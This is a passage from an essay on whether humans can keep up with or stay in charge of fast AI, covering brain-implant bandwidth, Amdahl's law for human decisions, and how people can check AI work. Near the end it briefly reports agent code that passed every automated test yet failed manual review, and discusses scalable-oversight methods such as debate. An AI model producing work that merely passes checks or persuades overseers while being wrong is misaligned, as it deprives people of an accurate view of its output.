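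A reader suggested that a smaller improvement could start the process early, because smarter people would find better ways to make people smarter. This would be an intelligence explosion in humans. But each round of enhancement would take about ten years with adults and a generation with children, whereas an AI agent in the study by Chen and colleagues could train a model and get its score in about half an hour.

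So enhancement needs a long delay in AI development unless the slowest forecasts are right. McCoy asks for slower progress but does not say how much slower. If AI able to replace researchers were five years away at the present pace, developers would have to slow to a fifth of that pace for it to take 25 years. No enhancement method is nearly ready, so a modest slowdown would not help.

### Two objections

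A pause of 25 years or more might not hold. Governments would have to maintain it through many elections while computers became cheaper and every country had a reason to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt, which would be much harder to achieve than an American one.

The same weakness can also count in favour of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen, who argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement will reduce the risk from AI, wrote in the *Overview* that delaying AI "only helps if you have an out". A pause could fail at any time, so people need to use it to reach something safer. This is a strong reason to start research on enhancement early, although it does not make a pause any more likely. Each year of progress made before a pause reduces the time the pause has to last by a year.

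The other objection is that slowing AI would also slow enhancement, because AI could speed up neurotechnology. OpenAI said it expects AI to accelerate bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering at Merge Labs, in a statement quoted in Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers was surprised that the overview didn't include giving the whole problem to an advanced AI. McCoy thinks AI systems are already able and eager to help, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI built specifically for biotechnology might help.

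AI could speed up the thinking in this work, such as designing an electrode or interpreting recordings. It could do much less to shorten the time patients take to heal, or the wait to find out whether an implant is still safe after five years. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first human patient to permission for a pivotal trial. AI research has fewer such delays, so if the same AI systems worked on both fields, AI would probably pull further ahead.

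AI that helps biologists would therefore be most useful during a pause in AI development, when it could not also speed up the development of more capable AI. But the pause would have to allow systems that are good at biology while stopping those that could take over AI research, and a general-purpose model may be capable of both.

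## Is bandwidth what holds a hybrid back?

Engineers are much closer to building a faster link between brain and computer than biologists are to making a smarter brain. How much a faster link would help depends on whether people are limited by how fast they think or how fast they communicate. Musk holds that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If he is right, premise 4 is largely an engineering problem, and more electrodes will help solve it. But if people think about as slowly as they talk, a faster link would let them communicate very little more.

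### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister argue that people think at about 10 bits per second. They gathered measurements from much of the past century, covering perception, movement, memory and games, and most were near that rate.

The quantity they estimated is the task-relevant information rate, the bits per second by which a person's choices actually change the outcome of a task. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The calculation starts from an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, which information theorists call entropy:

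H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible action a. Entropy alone is a poor measure of behaviour, because it grows with the precision of the measurement. An observer who records a typist's fingers to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre will find endless variety in their movements. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

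I = H(A) − H(A|C)

When someone copies a manuscript without mistakes, an observer who can see the manuscript knows which key comes next. The observer still can't predict how hard the finger will strike, but the subtraction removes this uncertainty because the force of a keystroke makes no difference to the text.

A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, which gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

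The last factor is small because English is highly predictable. Anyone who has read "Merry Christm" can supply the rest. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds about one bit to what a reader could already guess, whereas choosing freely among 32 keys would take five bits per keystroke. Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down drastically when they have to type random letters.

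The survey covers many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
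| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The results range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "about 10" is a rough centre, and Zheng and Meister warn that many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two. The figure for speaking is too high even by their own account, because it includes much of the redundancy of language. A talk at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits per second when counted the same way as typing. Reading seems to be three or four times as fast as typing. This difference is small compared with the factors of millions that interest them, but a fourfold gain would be valuable in an implant.

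A rate of 10 bits per second amounts to one choice among about 1,000 possibilities every second, because 2^10 is 1,024. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gave the example of a typist who could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Someone typing at this rate for eight hours would produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, about as much text as a short novel. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

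The senses take in far more than this. A cone cell, which detects colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits of raw signal per second. Each eye has about six million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before sending it down the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour, and nobody knows why billions of neurons together achieve no more than that.

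### Whether mouths and hands are to blame

Musk's own estimate of human output is even lower, at less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day. He and the two neuroscientists agree that people put out very little information but disagree about why.

To check whether these tests had only measured how fast people move their fingers and tongues, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, he spent about 5.5 seconds looking and the rest turning. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he should have needed far less time to look than to turn.

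Cherry still had to hold the cube in memory and show his answer with his hands, so his result doesn't measure thought alone. Yet the body seems to have capacity to spare. Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics did a rough calculation in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 14 groups of joints can each take only ten positions and are recorded ten times a second, describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, at least nine times the highest rate in the survey. Angle has a commercial reason to blame the body, but he concludes that on these figures the mind limits the body.

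Musk's example of the bouquet is harder to dismiss, because most people feel they can picture more than they can say. Zheng and Meister reply that people overestimate how much they see. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, but the whole scene feels sharp because detail appears wherever a person looks. They suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them. An imagined bouquet may be just as sketchy, and someone who seems to see every petal may be unable to say how many there are.

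Zheng and Meister think people make the same mistake about thought in general, and call it the Musk illusion. A person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, and so feels able to do all of them at once, but in practice does them one after another. They predict that with an implant Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

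### Jiang's account of why the gains should flatten

An implant might still speed people up a good deal before it met this limit. In July 2026, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang set out how the gains might grow with the size of the device. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities, each narrower than the one before:

1. **Interface capacity.** This is how many neural signals the device can record or stimulate, and it is what companies usually mean by bandwidth.
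2. **Decodable brain states.** These are the differences in brain activity that software can reliably tell apart.
3. **Confirmed expression.** This is what the person selects, recognises and accepts as their own.

Suppose an implant detects that the word "idiot" has become active in a user's brain during a meeting. The user may be about to say it, may be trying not to, or may have just read it in an email. Until the user confirms the word, the device has data about the brain but no message to send. A more sensitive implant would detect more such words, and the user would have more of them to accept or reject. Jiang accepts that prediction can reduce this effort, as it does on a phone keyboard, but expects confirmation to take a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster.

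The gains also flatten because much of what looks like rapid thinking happens outside the high-level choice. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, perhaps a few times a second. Practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. An implant that recorded every muscle command would collect far more signal but no more decisions. Conversation is similar, because a short remark can mean a great deal to someone who already knows the background.

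Jiang also argues from evolution. Across mammals, brain volume varies several thousandfold, yet the brain's main rhythms keep similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to keep pace with muscles, whose basic proteins hardly differ between species. A stream of intentions running thousands of times faster than the body would have had no use. This argument is quite speculative. It gives a reason to doubt that evolution produced a much faster stream, but no direct evidence about how fast thoughts can form.

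Extra electrodes can still be useful. Angle points out that police need a high-resolution camera to photograph a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, brain signals are noisy and spread over many neurons, so a device may have to record an enormous amount of data to recover one simple choice reliably. The extra raw bandwidth then improves accuracy, which may matter more than speed to a paralysed person.

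### How fast implants are

If the limit lies in the brain, implants should improve quickly until they reach ordinary human rates and then slow down. Cursor control has so far followed the first half of this pattern. Researchers often test it with Webgrid, a game of selecting squares on a grid. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* describes a 30-by-30 version. Picking one of its 900 squares conveys 9.8 bits, so a score of 10 bits per second means roughly one correct choice every second.

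In 2017, three people with earlier implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in a Stanford study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk later predicted that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude. In January 2026, the company reported that several of its 21 participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people reach with a mouse, and that one had passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is about three times the best result of 2017 and excellent news for people who cannot move, but it is still close to the rate of an able-bodied person using a mouse.

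Implants that decode words are still slower than ordinary speech. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has used one for nearly two years and has communicated more than 1.9 million words with it, at an average of 56 a minute (bdnews24.com, *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis*, 2026). He uses it without researchers present, but its 99 per cent accuracy was measured in controlled tests (Constantin, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, 2026). An older system with a vocabulary of 125,000 words decoded 62 words a minute but got 23.8 per cent of them wrong, according to Live in the Future. Another system, the fastest of the three, averaged 78 words a minute.

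Some people type with an implant instead, by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant reached a top speed of 22 words a minute. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, was slower, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

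The table compares these results with unaided speech and typing. The bit figures are approximate and use the same method as the typing calculation, with no deduction for errors. The average typist's speed comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers that The New York Times (2024) described.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Words wrong | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 (best) | 1.8 | 1.6% | 2 |
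| Implant, Harrell's speech | 56 | 4.7 | 1% in controlled tests | 1 |
| Implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% | 1 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 | – | 168,000 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 | – | – |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 | 13 | – | – |

Harrell's record also suggests that the limit on how much a person says is something other than speed. At 56 words a minute, 1.9 million words take about 565 hours, or less than an hour a day over nearly two years. Musk's daily average includes the time a person spends silent, and a faster link would not give that person more to say.

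Leaving the body out seems to save a little time. In November 2026, a team in Shanghai reported results from a woman with ALS who speaks Mandarin through two implants, one of which reads the brain signals for tone. According to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026), she produced about 80 characters a minute with over 95 per cent accuracy when she attempted to speak aloud, and about 110 with over 90 per cent accuracy when she spoke silently. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a man with an implant reacted faster in a braking test than 18 of 20 able-bodied people, though he was less accurate than they were in a simpler reaction test. Both gains are in the tens of per cent and come from one person each, and braking depends more on latency than on bandwidth.

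Paradromics advertises a much higher rate for its Connexus implant. *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second, which it describes as more than 20 times faster than Neuralink's initial results. To get this figure, researchers played sounds to sheep and measured how much information about the sounds the implant could recover from the auditory cortex. A poster from Paradromics (2026) gives averages of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for another.

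The sheep, though, were hearing sounds and not choosing anything. In Jiang's terms, the test measures decodable brain states, whereas a Webgrid score measures a person's choices, so the ratio between them means very little. Paradromics itself cautions that performance on its benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications". In September 2026, the company announced that its first human participant had used Connexus to speak in her own words, including on a call to her grandchildren. Measuring how many bits per second she can choose would be much more informative than the sheep result.

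### Writing to the brain

Progress in sending information into the brain has been slower than in reading it out. Cochlear implants remain the main success. Jiang notes that producing a feeling of touch through electrical stimulation has also helped people control robotic arms.

Artificial vision has gone badly. In some forms of blindness, the light-detecting cells die but the nerve cells behind them survive, so engineers put electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, every patient with such an implant is still legally blind. The main companies behind the devices have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink is now making its own attempt with an implant called Blindsight. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*,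 Musk announced its launch in January 2026. Neuralink has not yet reported any results in patients.

Zheng and Meister recommend giving blind people a spoken description of their surroundings, because nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from a scene. Angle agrees that this is more useful at present than an implant that produces 100 tiny flashes of light, but objects that people who want to see again do not want a narrator. That is a good reason to keep working on artificial vision. But a hybrid's aim is to know what the AI has found out, and a description may be enough for that. Bostrom made much the same point about eyes and screens.

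A merger would ideally deliver knowledge and abilities as well as sensations. Jiang considers skills separately from facts and thinks nobody will be able to download a skill by stimulating the brain. A pianist's ability depends on her hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes, which she has adjusted to one another over years of practice. A device that copied her cortical activity into another brain would send instructions meant for the pianist's hands. Similarly, a cyclist learns to balance by wobbling and correcting the wobble. Stimulation might speed up this learning with better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise.

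Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, which do not depend on the body in this way. Naam had these in mind when he imagined someone suddenly understanding *Moby Dick*. The novel has about 200,000 words, or roughly a million bits by the typing calculation, and takes six to ten hours to read at the rates in the survey. To deliver it in one second, a device would have to write about 100,000 times faster than the typical human rate. It would also have to bypass the process by which people normally come to understand a book, which no implant has yet done for even one sentence.

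### A bonobo with a perfect implant

More channels might not make a person think any better, even if they worked perfectly. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, an undated essay by Serruya, argues that a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink would still have a bonobo's mind. Bonobos and humans have eyes that work at similar speeds, ears with a similar range, and hands and vocal tracts with similar freedom of movement. Their minds differ because human brains have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex, circuits specialised for language and much else.

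This is a convincing reply to investors who expect extra channels alone to make people smarter. It is a weaker objection to merging with AI, because a supporter would say that the AI supplies the missing intelligence. A bonobo linked to a superintelligent AI would be part of a very capable system. But the bonobo would not understand what the system was doing, and it would contribute roughly what the AI could learn by watching whether it reached for the fruit. A person linked to a mind as far above humans as humans are above bonobos might contribute in a similar way. The comparison therefore counts most against the strong reading of premise 5, on which the person shares in the AI's understanding.

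The comparison also leaves out how much a human brain depends on language. A child who grew up without any language would be unable to do most of what humans are known for, so connections between people evidently matter a great deal once the brain at each end can use them. Serruya seems to accept something like this, since the essay ends by proposing an artificial substrate, built on the same kinds of circuit as the brain, that would develop alongside it. Nobody has built such a substrate, which would be closer to Kurzweil's extra neocortex than to Musk's faster cable.

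### Ways round the limit

The case against Musk has gaps. All the figures in the survey come from people who acted through their bodies on tasks with right answers. Jiang concedes that these measurements leave room for a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and calls its size an empirical question. The evidence from Cherry and the memory champions makes a large hidden stream less likely but does not rule it out. Nobody has put a high-capacity implant in a healthy person and asked them to communicate as fast as they can think.

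The brain does a lot of fast processing that involves no deliberate choice. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Zheng and Meister's answer on unconscious learning is weaker. They discuss an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges across a range of only about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180. Learning this takes log₂(180/40) bits, or about two. The calculation is correct, but it covers one simple kind of learning, and the brain may absorb more in ways that nobody has measured.

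Angle makes a related point with an imaginary carnival game. The player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each decision is one bit. Recognising the animal in a cluttered picture, aiming and adjusting the throw involve far more information and make up most of the player's experience. Angle suggests that implants could connect to intermediate levels of the brain, between raw sensation and final decision, where a modest amount of data might produce a rich experience.

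Such a link could also let an AI learn from a person without waiting for them to make a decision. Jiang lists error signals, emotion, fatigue and half-prepared actions among the states that better implants might read. An AI drafting a speech could detect the speaker's irritation at a sentence and rewrite it before the speaker had worked out what was wrong. Over a day it might learn far more than 36 kilobytes about what the speaker likes. This would help Pugnet's plan to train AI on brain recordings, regardless of how fast conscious thought is.

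But people's reactions can differ from their decisions. A patient's brain may register fear at the mention of surgery that the patient, on reflection, wants to have. The AI would need to know which reactions the person stands by, and the person can tell it no faster than people ordinarily communicate. A short general instruction could help a good deal. For example, "ignore my fear of needles, but take my boredom seriously" would settle how the AI should treat thousands of later signals.

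A more radical change would let a person think about several things at once. People seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one. "If we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel", Meister told Scientific American, the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspected that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

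He may be right, but it is hard to be confident about a limit that nobody can explain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies, and a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the problem. One of their guesses is that the brain uses the remaining neurons to switch rapidly between thousands of small tasks. If the obstacle turned out to be some particular piece of routing, extra connections like those Benson-Tilsen proposed might ease it. Even so, 1,000 trains of thought at 10 bits per second each would total only 10,000 bits per second, a hundred-millionth of the terabit per second that Musk imagines for an AI.

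### The bandwidth premise that survives

Low bandwidth is what holds back people who cannot speak or move, and implants are removing that obstacle. For healthy people, premise 4 holds in a modest form. They already talk at about 13 bits per second, and an implant might triple or quadruple that rate if it could raise output to the highest rates in the survey. By niplav's argument, that gain would offset two years of progress in an AI that doubled in capability every year.

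Musk's argument depends on a stronger claim, that people have many finished thoughts they can't express fast enough. For deliberate choices, the evidence is against this. That would change if a volunteer used an implant to make hundreds of bits of genuine choices per second, which companies will be able to test as implants improve. Until then, the best guess is that even a person with a perfect link would seem to a fast AI much like the tree in Musk's comparison.

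It is still an open question whether an AI could learn what people want from brain activity that they never put into words. That might help it serve them better, but it would not make them decide any faster. This does little to weaken the case for partnership without implants, since speech already runs close to the rate at which people can choose. As with Kitamura's ceiling on consent, a limit on the number of choices does not limit how much each choice can decide.

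## Can a slow human stay in charge by deciding at a higher level?

A person who makes few decisions could still direct a very fast AI if one decision can settle any amount of work. Premise 3 of the merger argument, that people can keep moving up to more abstract decisions, relies on that condition. As the AI gets faster, each decision has to cover more work, and the person must still control what the work is for.

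### Brain speed and decision speed

A faster link between the human and the AI shortens only part of a hybrid's wait for the human's answer. Suppose a manager takes four minutes to read the AI's report, five to think and one to type a reply. A perfect implant would remove the minute of typing and might shorten the reading, but the five minutes of thinking would remain. Jiang similarly expects that implants can help people express a goal faster, but that people may form the next goal hardly any faster.

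People can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on. Reading a page takes a minute or two, and a decision of any importance takes minutes to days. The brain is slow partly because its components are slow. Its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and its nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second. Processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

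AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concludes that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous amount in parallel at each step, which suits recognising a face much better than following a long calculation. At a hundred steps a second, a 10-minute decision contains 60,000 steps. A two-gigahertz processor runs that many cycles in 30 millionths of a second.

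One processor cycle does far less than one step in a brain, so the comparison overstates the machine's speed advantage. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, allows for this by assuming that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations to match one neural operation. If a transistor performs a billion operations a second and a neuron performs a hundred, the machine would still be 10,000 times as fast.

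AI agents are nowhere near that yet. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, partly because they take fewer actions. A language model performs a vast number of operations for every word, often writes long reasoning before it answers, and has to wait for the programs it runs.

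Some of this delay is avoidable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that an OpenAI model answering without writing out any reasoning first succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a job gains when only part of it speeds up. The usual formula is:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

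Here p is the share of the work that can be sped up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing a candidate design, and AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the job only 1.25 times faster, because the other four fifths would take as long as before.

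In a hybrid, the human's thinking does not speed up. Suppose a 10-minute human decision governs 10 hours of AI work. At the original speed, the job takes 610 minutes. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its work takes six minutes and the whole job takes 16, so the speedup S is about 38. However fast the AI gets, the job takes at least 10 minutes, so S can never exceed 61.

The person can escape this limit by making each decision cover more work. If a decision takes 10 minutes, the AI must have at least 10 minutes of work to do afterward for the human to take no more than half the total time. At 1,000 times its original speed, the AI does in those 10 minutes what would have taken it 10,000 minutes before, or about 167 hours.

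| AI speed | Time for the 10-hour job, with the decision | Human share of the time | Original-speed work each decision must govern for the human to take half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 610 minutes | 1.6% | 10 minutes |
| 10× | 70 minutes | 14% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100× | 16 minutes | 63% | 17 hours |
| 1,000× | 10.6 minutes | 94% | 167 hours, about a month of full-time work |
| 10,000× | 10.06 minutes | 99% | 1,667 hours, about ten months |

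Deciding at a higher level can therefore make up for a person's slowness, provided that the work each decision covers grows as fast as the AI's speed and each decision still takes 10 minutes. If the person needed a whole day to decide on a month of work, an AI at 1,000 times speed would again spend nearly all its time waiting.

A month of work per decision is now plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what agents can do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 167 hours, about a month of work, in seven or eight months.

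But METR's headline figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and someone who hands over a month of work will want better odds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is always much shorter, as a guide to how much a person can hand over without review.

The tasks in the tests are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those for real work inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80 per cent success. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In real work, people still have to step in much sooner than the benchmark estimates suggest.

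At present speeds, human decisions add little delay. If an agent is five times as fast as a person, the 10-hour job takes 130 minutes, and the decision takes up only 8 per cent of that. Evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also suggests that humans are not yet a serious obstacle. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

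Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is also consistent with the critics' view, because by Amdahl's law a job can go twice as fast even if people still do half of the original work at their old pace. A doubling is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 100 times the speed.

Most projects also have slow parts other than people. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that a clinical trial takes years even if an AI designs the drug in seconds. A 10-minute human decision would make little difference to such a project. Human delay matters most in work that is all thinking and computing, such as software, mathematics and parts of AI research.

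### What a short instruction leaves open

At 10 bits per second, a person can convey at most 6,000 bits in 10 minutes, or about 1,200 words, if they spend none of that time reading or thinking. If those words govern 10 hours of the AI's work, they provide 120 words of instruction per hour. Over 167 hours, that falls to about seven words per hour, and over 1,667 hours, to less than one. The AI has to fill in everything else from what it already knows about the person's wishes.

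Liang has a simple model of what this costs. A task consists of E small decisions. The person has to specify the ones that the AI cannot predict, check the results, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that the AI can handle. The total human effort is:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that the AI cannot predict, and the other three terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better AI makes the bracket smaller, but as long as the bracket stays above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort.

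In one of Liang's simulations, a person needed 1.05 units of effort per decision when the AI could infer none of their wishes. When it could infer 99 per cent of them, the person needed only 0.06 units, nearly all of it for checking. The person could therefore direct about 17 times as much work with the same effort. This is a large gain, but a faster AI would not increase it.

If this model is right, premise 3 fails, because each decision can cover only a limited amount. But Liang largely assumes this result, and describes the step as "essentially bookkeeping". The model treats the small decisions as independent, whereas abstraction is meant to let one high-level choice settle many of them together.

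Liang replies that a short instruction often leaves out preferences the person still has. Suppose someone gives an AI $10,000 and asks for an app that will bring in $100,000 a year. The result is easy to measure, but the instruction leaves open whether the person would accept an app of doubtful legality, one that collapses in its sixth month, or one for customers they can't support. They may not know until they see what the AI proposes, and each answer they give is a further instruction.

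Ashby's imagined target of fewer than 100,000 unemployed has the same weakness. A government could meet it by redefining unemployment or by conscripting everyone out of work. Ashby would presumably have rejected both, but the target does not rule them out.

The disagreement is about how quickly these hidden preferences accumulate as tasks grow. Liang expects their number to grow in proportion to the task. This seems too pessimistic for familiar work. Someone who has told an assistant once not to break the law doesn't have to repeat it for every project, so a month of routine work might raise only a few new questions. Liang's assumption is more plausible for work unlike anything the person has considered, and a superintelligence would presumably do a lot of that.

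High-level choices can still be extremely valuable. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on how intelligence affects productivity, gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each. The project then takes four times as long, and in a larger project such effects multiply through many more levels. This supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that the human should make the high-level choices. If the AI is better at planning, it should write the plan. The human has a stronger claim to deciding what the plan is for.

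### Whether the levels run out

Consider a series of increasingly abstract instructions to an AI:

1. Test this electrolyte.
2. Find a cheaper battery.
3. Make electricity cheaper to store.
4. Make people better off.
5. Do what is good.

Each instruction in the list gives a reason for the one above it. Instructions further down cover more work but specify less about the result.

Someone who asks the AI to make people better off also tells it almost nothing new. If the AI was already 99 per cent sure that they would choose this goal over the alternative, learning their choice gives it only about 0.08 bits of information on average. They need to state the goal only once, and when the AI comes back ten minutes later for its next decision, they have no higher goal to give it.

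Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that people can keep moving to higher levels forever. Ball could answer, as he did with the history of writing, that people cannot describe a level of thought before they reach it. Such levels may well exist, but a new one would keep the human useful only if people could work there and the AI could not. There is no reason to expect that if the AI surpasses people in virtually every domain.

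People do have many choices to make close to the top. Even those who agree that everyone should be better off disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth, how much the living should sacrifice for future generations, and how much animals matter. More intelligence would help them see the consequences, but it might not settle which consequences they should prefer. These choices give the person a lasting role, though it comes from their authority to choose rather than superior skill. The person would stay at roughly the same level of abstraction and answer new questions as they arose.

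### Checking the result

Someone in charge also needs to know whether the AI has done what they asked. For a few kinds of work, the time needed to check this hardly depends on the size of the job. The clearest case is a computer-checked proof. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the AI writes the proof, and a program checks every step. The mathematician has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

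The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because a program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But many experts can examine and debate a page of definitions for as long as they like, which nobody could do with a million lines of proof.

Software is harder to check because automatic tests cover only what somebody thought to test. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the more code they write, the more there is to review.

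*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that Faros AI collected in 2025 from over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more code changes. The average change was 154 per cent larger, review time rose by 91 per cent, and the number of bugs rose by 9 per cent. These teams may have differed from the others in more than their use of AI, but Amdahl's law would predict this pattern, because when writing code gets faster, the delay moves to the people who review it.

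Checking may not scale at all for strategies. A government might ask an AI for a 20-year energy plan and receive it a minute later. Officials can check the arithmetic and the sources, but the plan's success depends on how voters, foreign governments and prices behave over two decades, and officials cannot test two plans over the same period to see which works better. Much of their evidence will be the AI's own explanation, which could be persuasive but wrong.

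METR faced a small version of this problem in November, when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its researchers had to score the designs themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff considered none of the designs useful. They could judge this because they understood evaluations better than the models did. Had the models understood the subject better, the staff might have struggled to tell an excellent design from one that only looked excellent.

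Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI claims that a plan with 1,000 steps will work and the other claims it will fail. They can narrow their disagreement to one half of the plan, then to half of that, and so on. After about 10 rounds, the judge has a single step to examine.

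If this works, the amount of checking grows far more slowly than the plan. But the fault has to lie in one step, and the judge has to be able to recognise it there. A debate about the energy plan might come down to whether a neighbouring country will keep its promises, and the debate would not make the judge any better at predicting that.

How often a person has to check also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. As Liang points out, an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 36.6 per cent of the time. To keep an 80 per cent chance of no errors between checks, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, they have to check every 223 steps.

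Liang treats this as a heavy burden because each additional nine of accuracy takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But if each nine lets an AI do 10 times as much work per human decision, the burden seems lighter than Liang suggests. To go from 10 hours of work per decision to 167, an AI would have to make mistakes about 17 times less often, which developers may well achieve.

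This calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently. An AI that has misunderstood what the person wants will repeat that mistake throughout, however accurately it carries out each step.

### Working in parallel

Defenders of the hybrid can object that Amdahl's law, as used above, leaves the AI idle while the person thinks, when it could work on something else. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes the same point about chip design, where the time a project takes depends on its longest chain of dependent steps and on when people are available. A person with many projects could decide about one while AI systems worked on the others.

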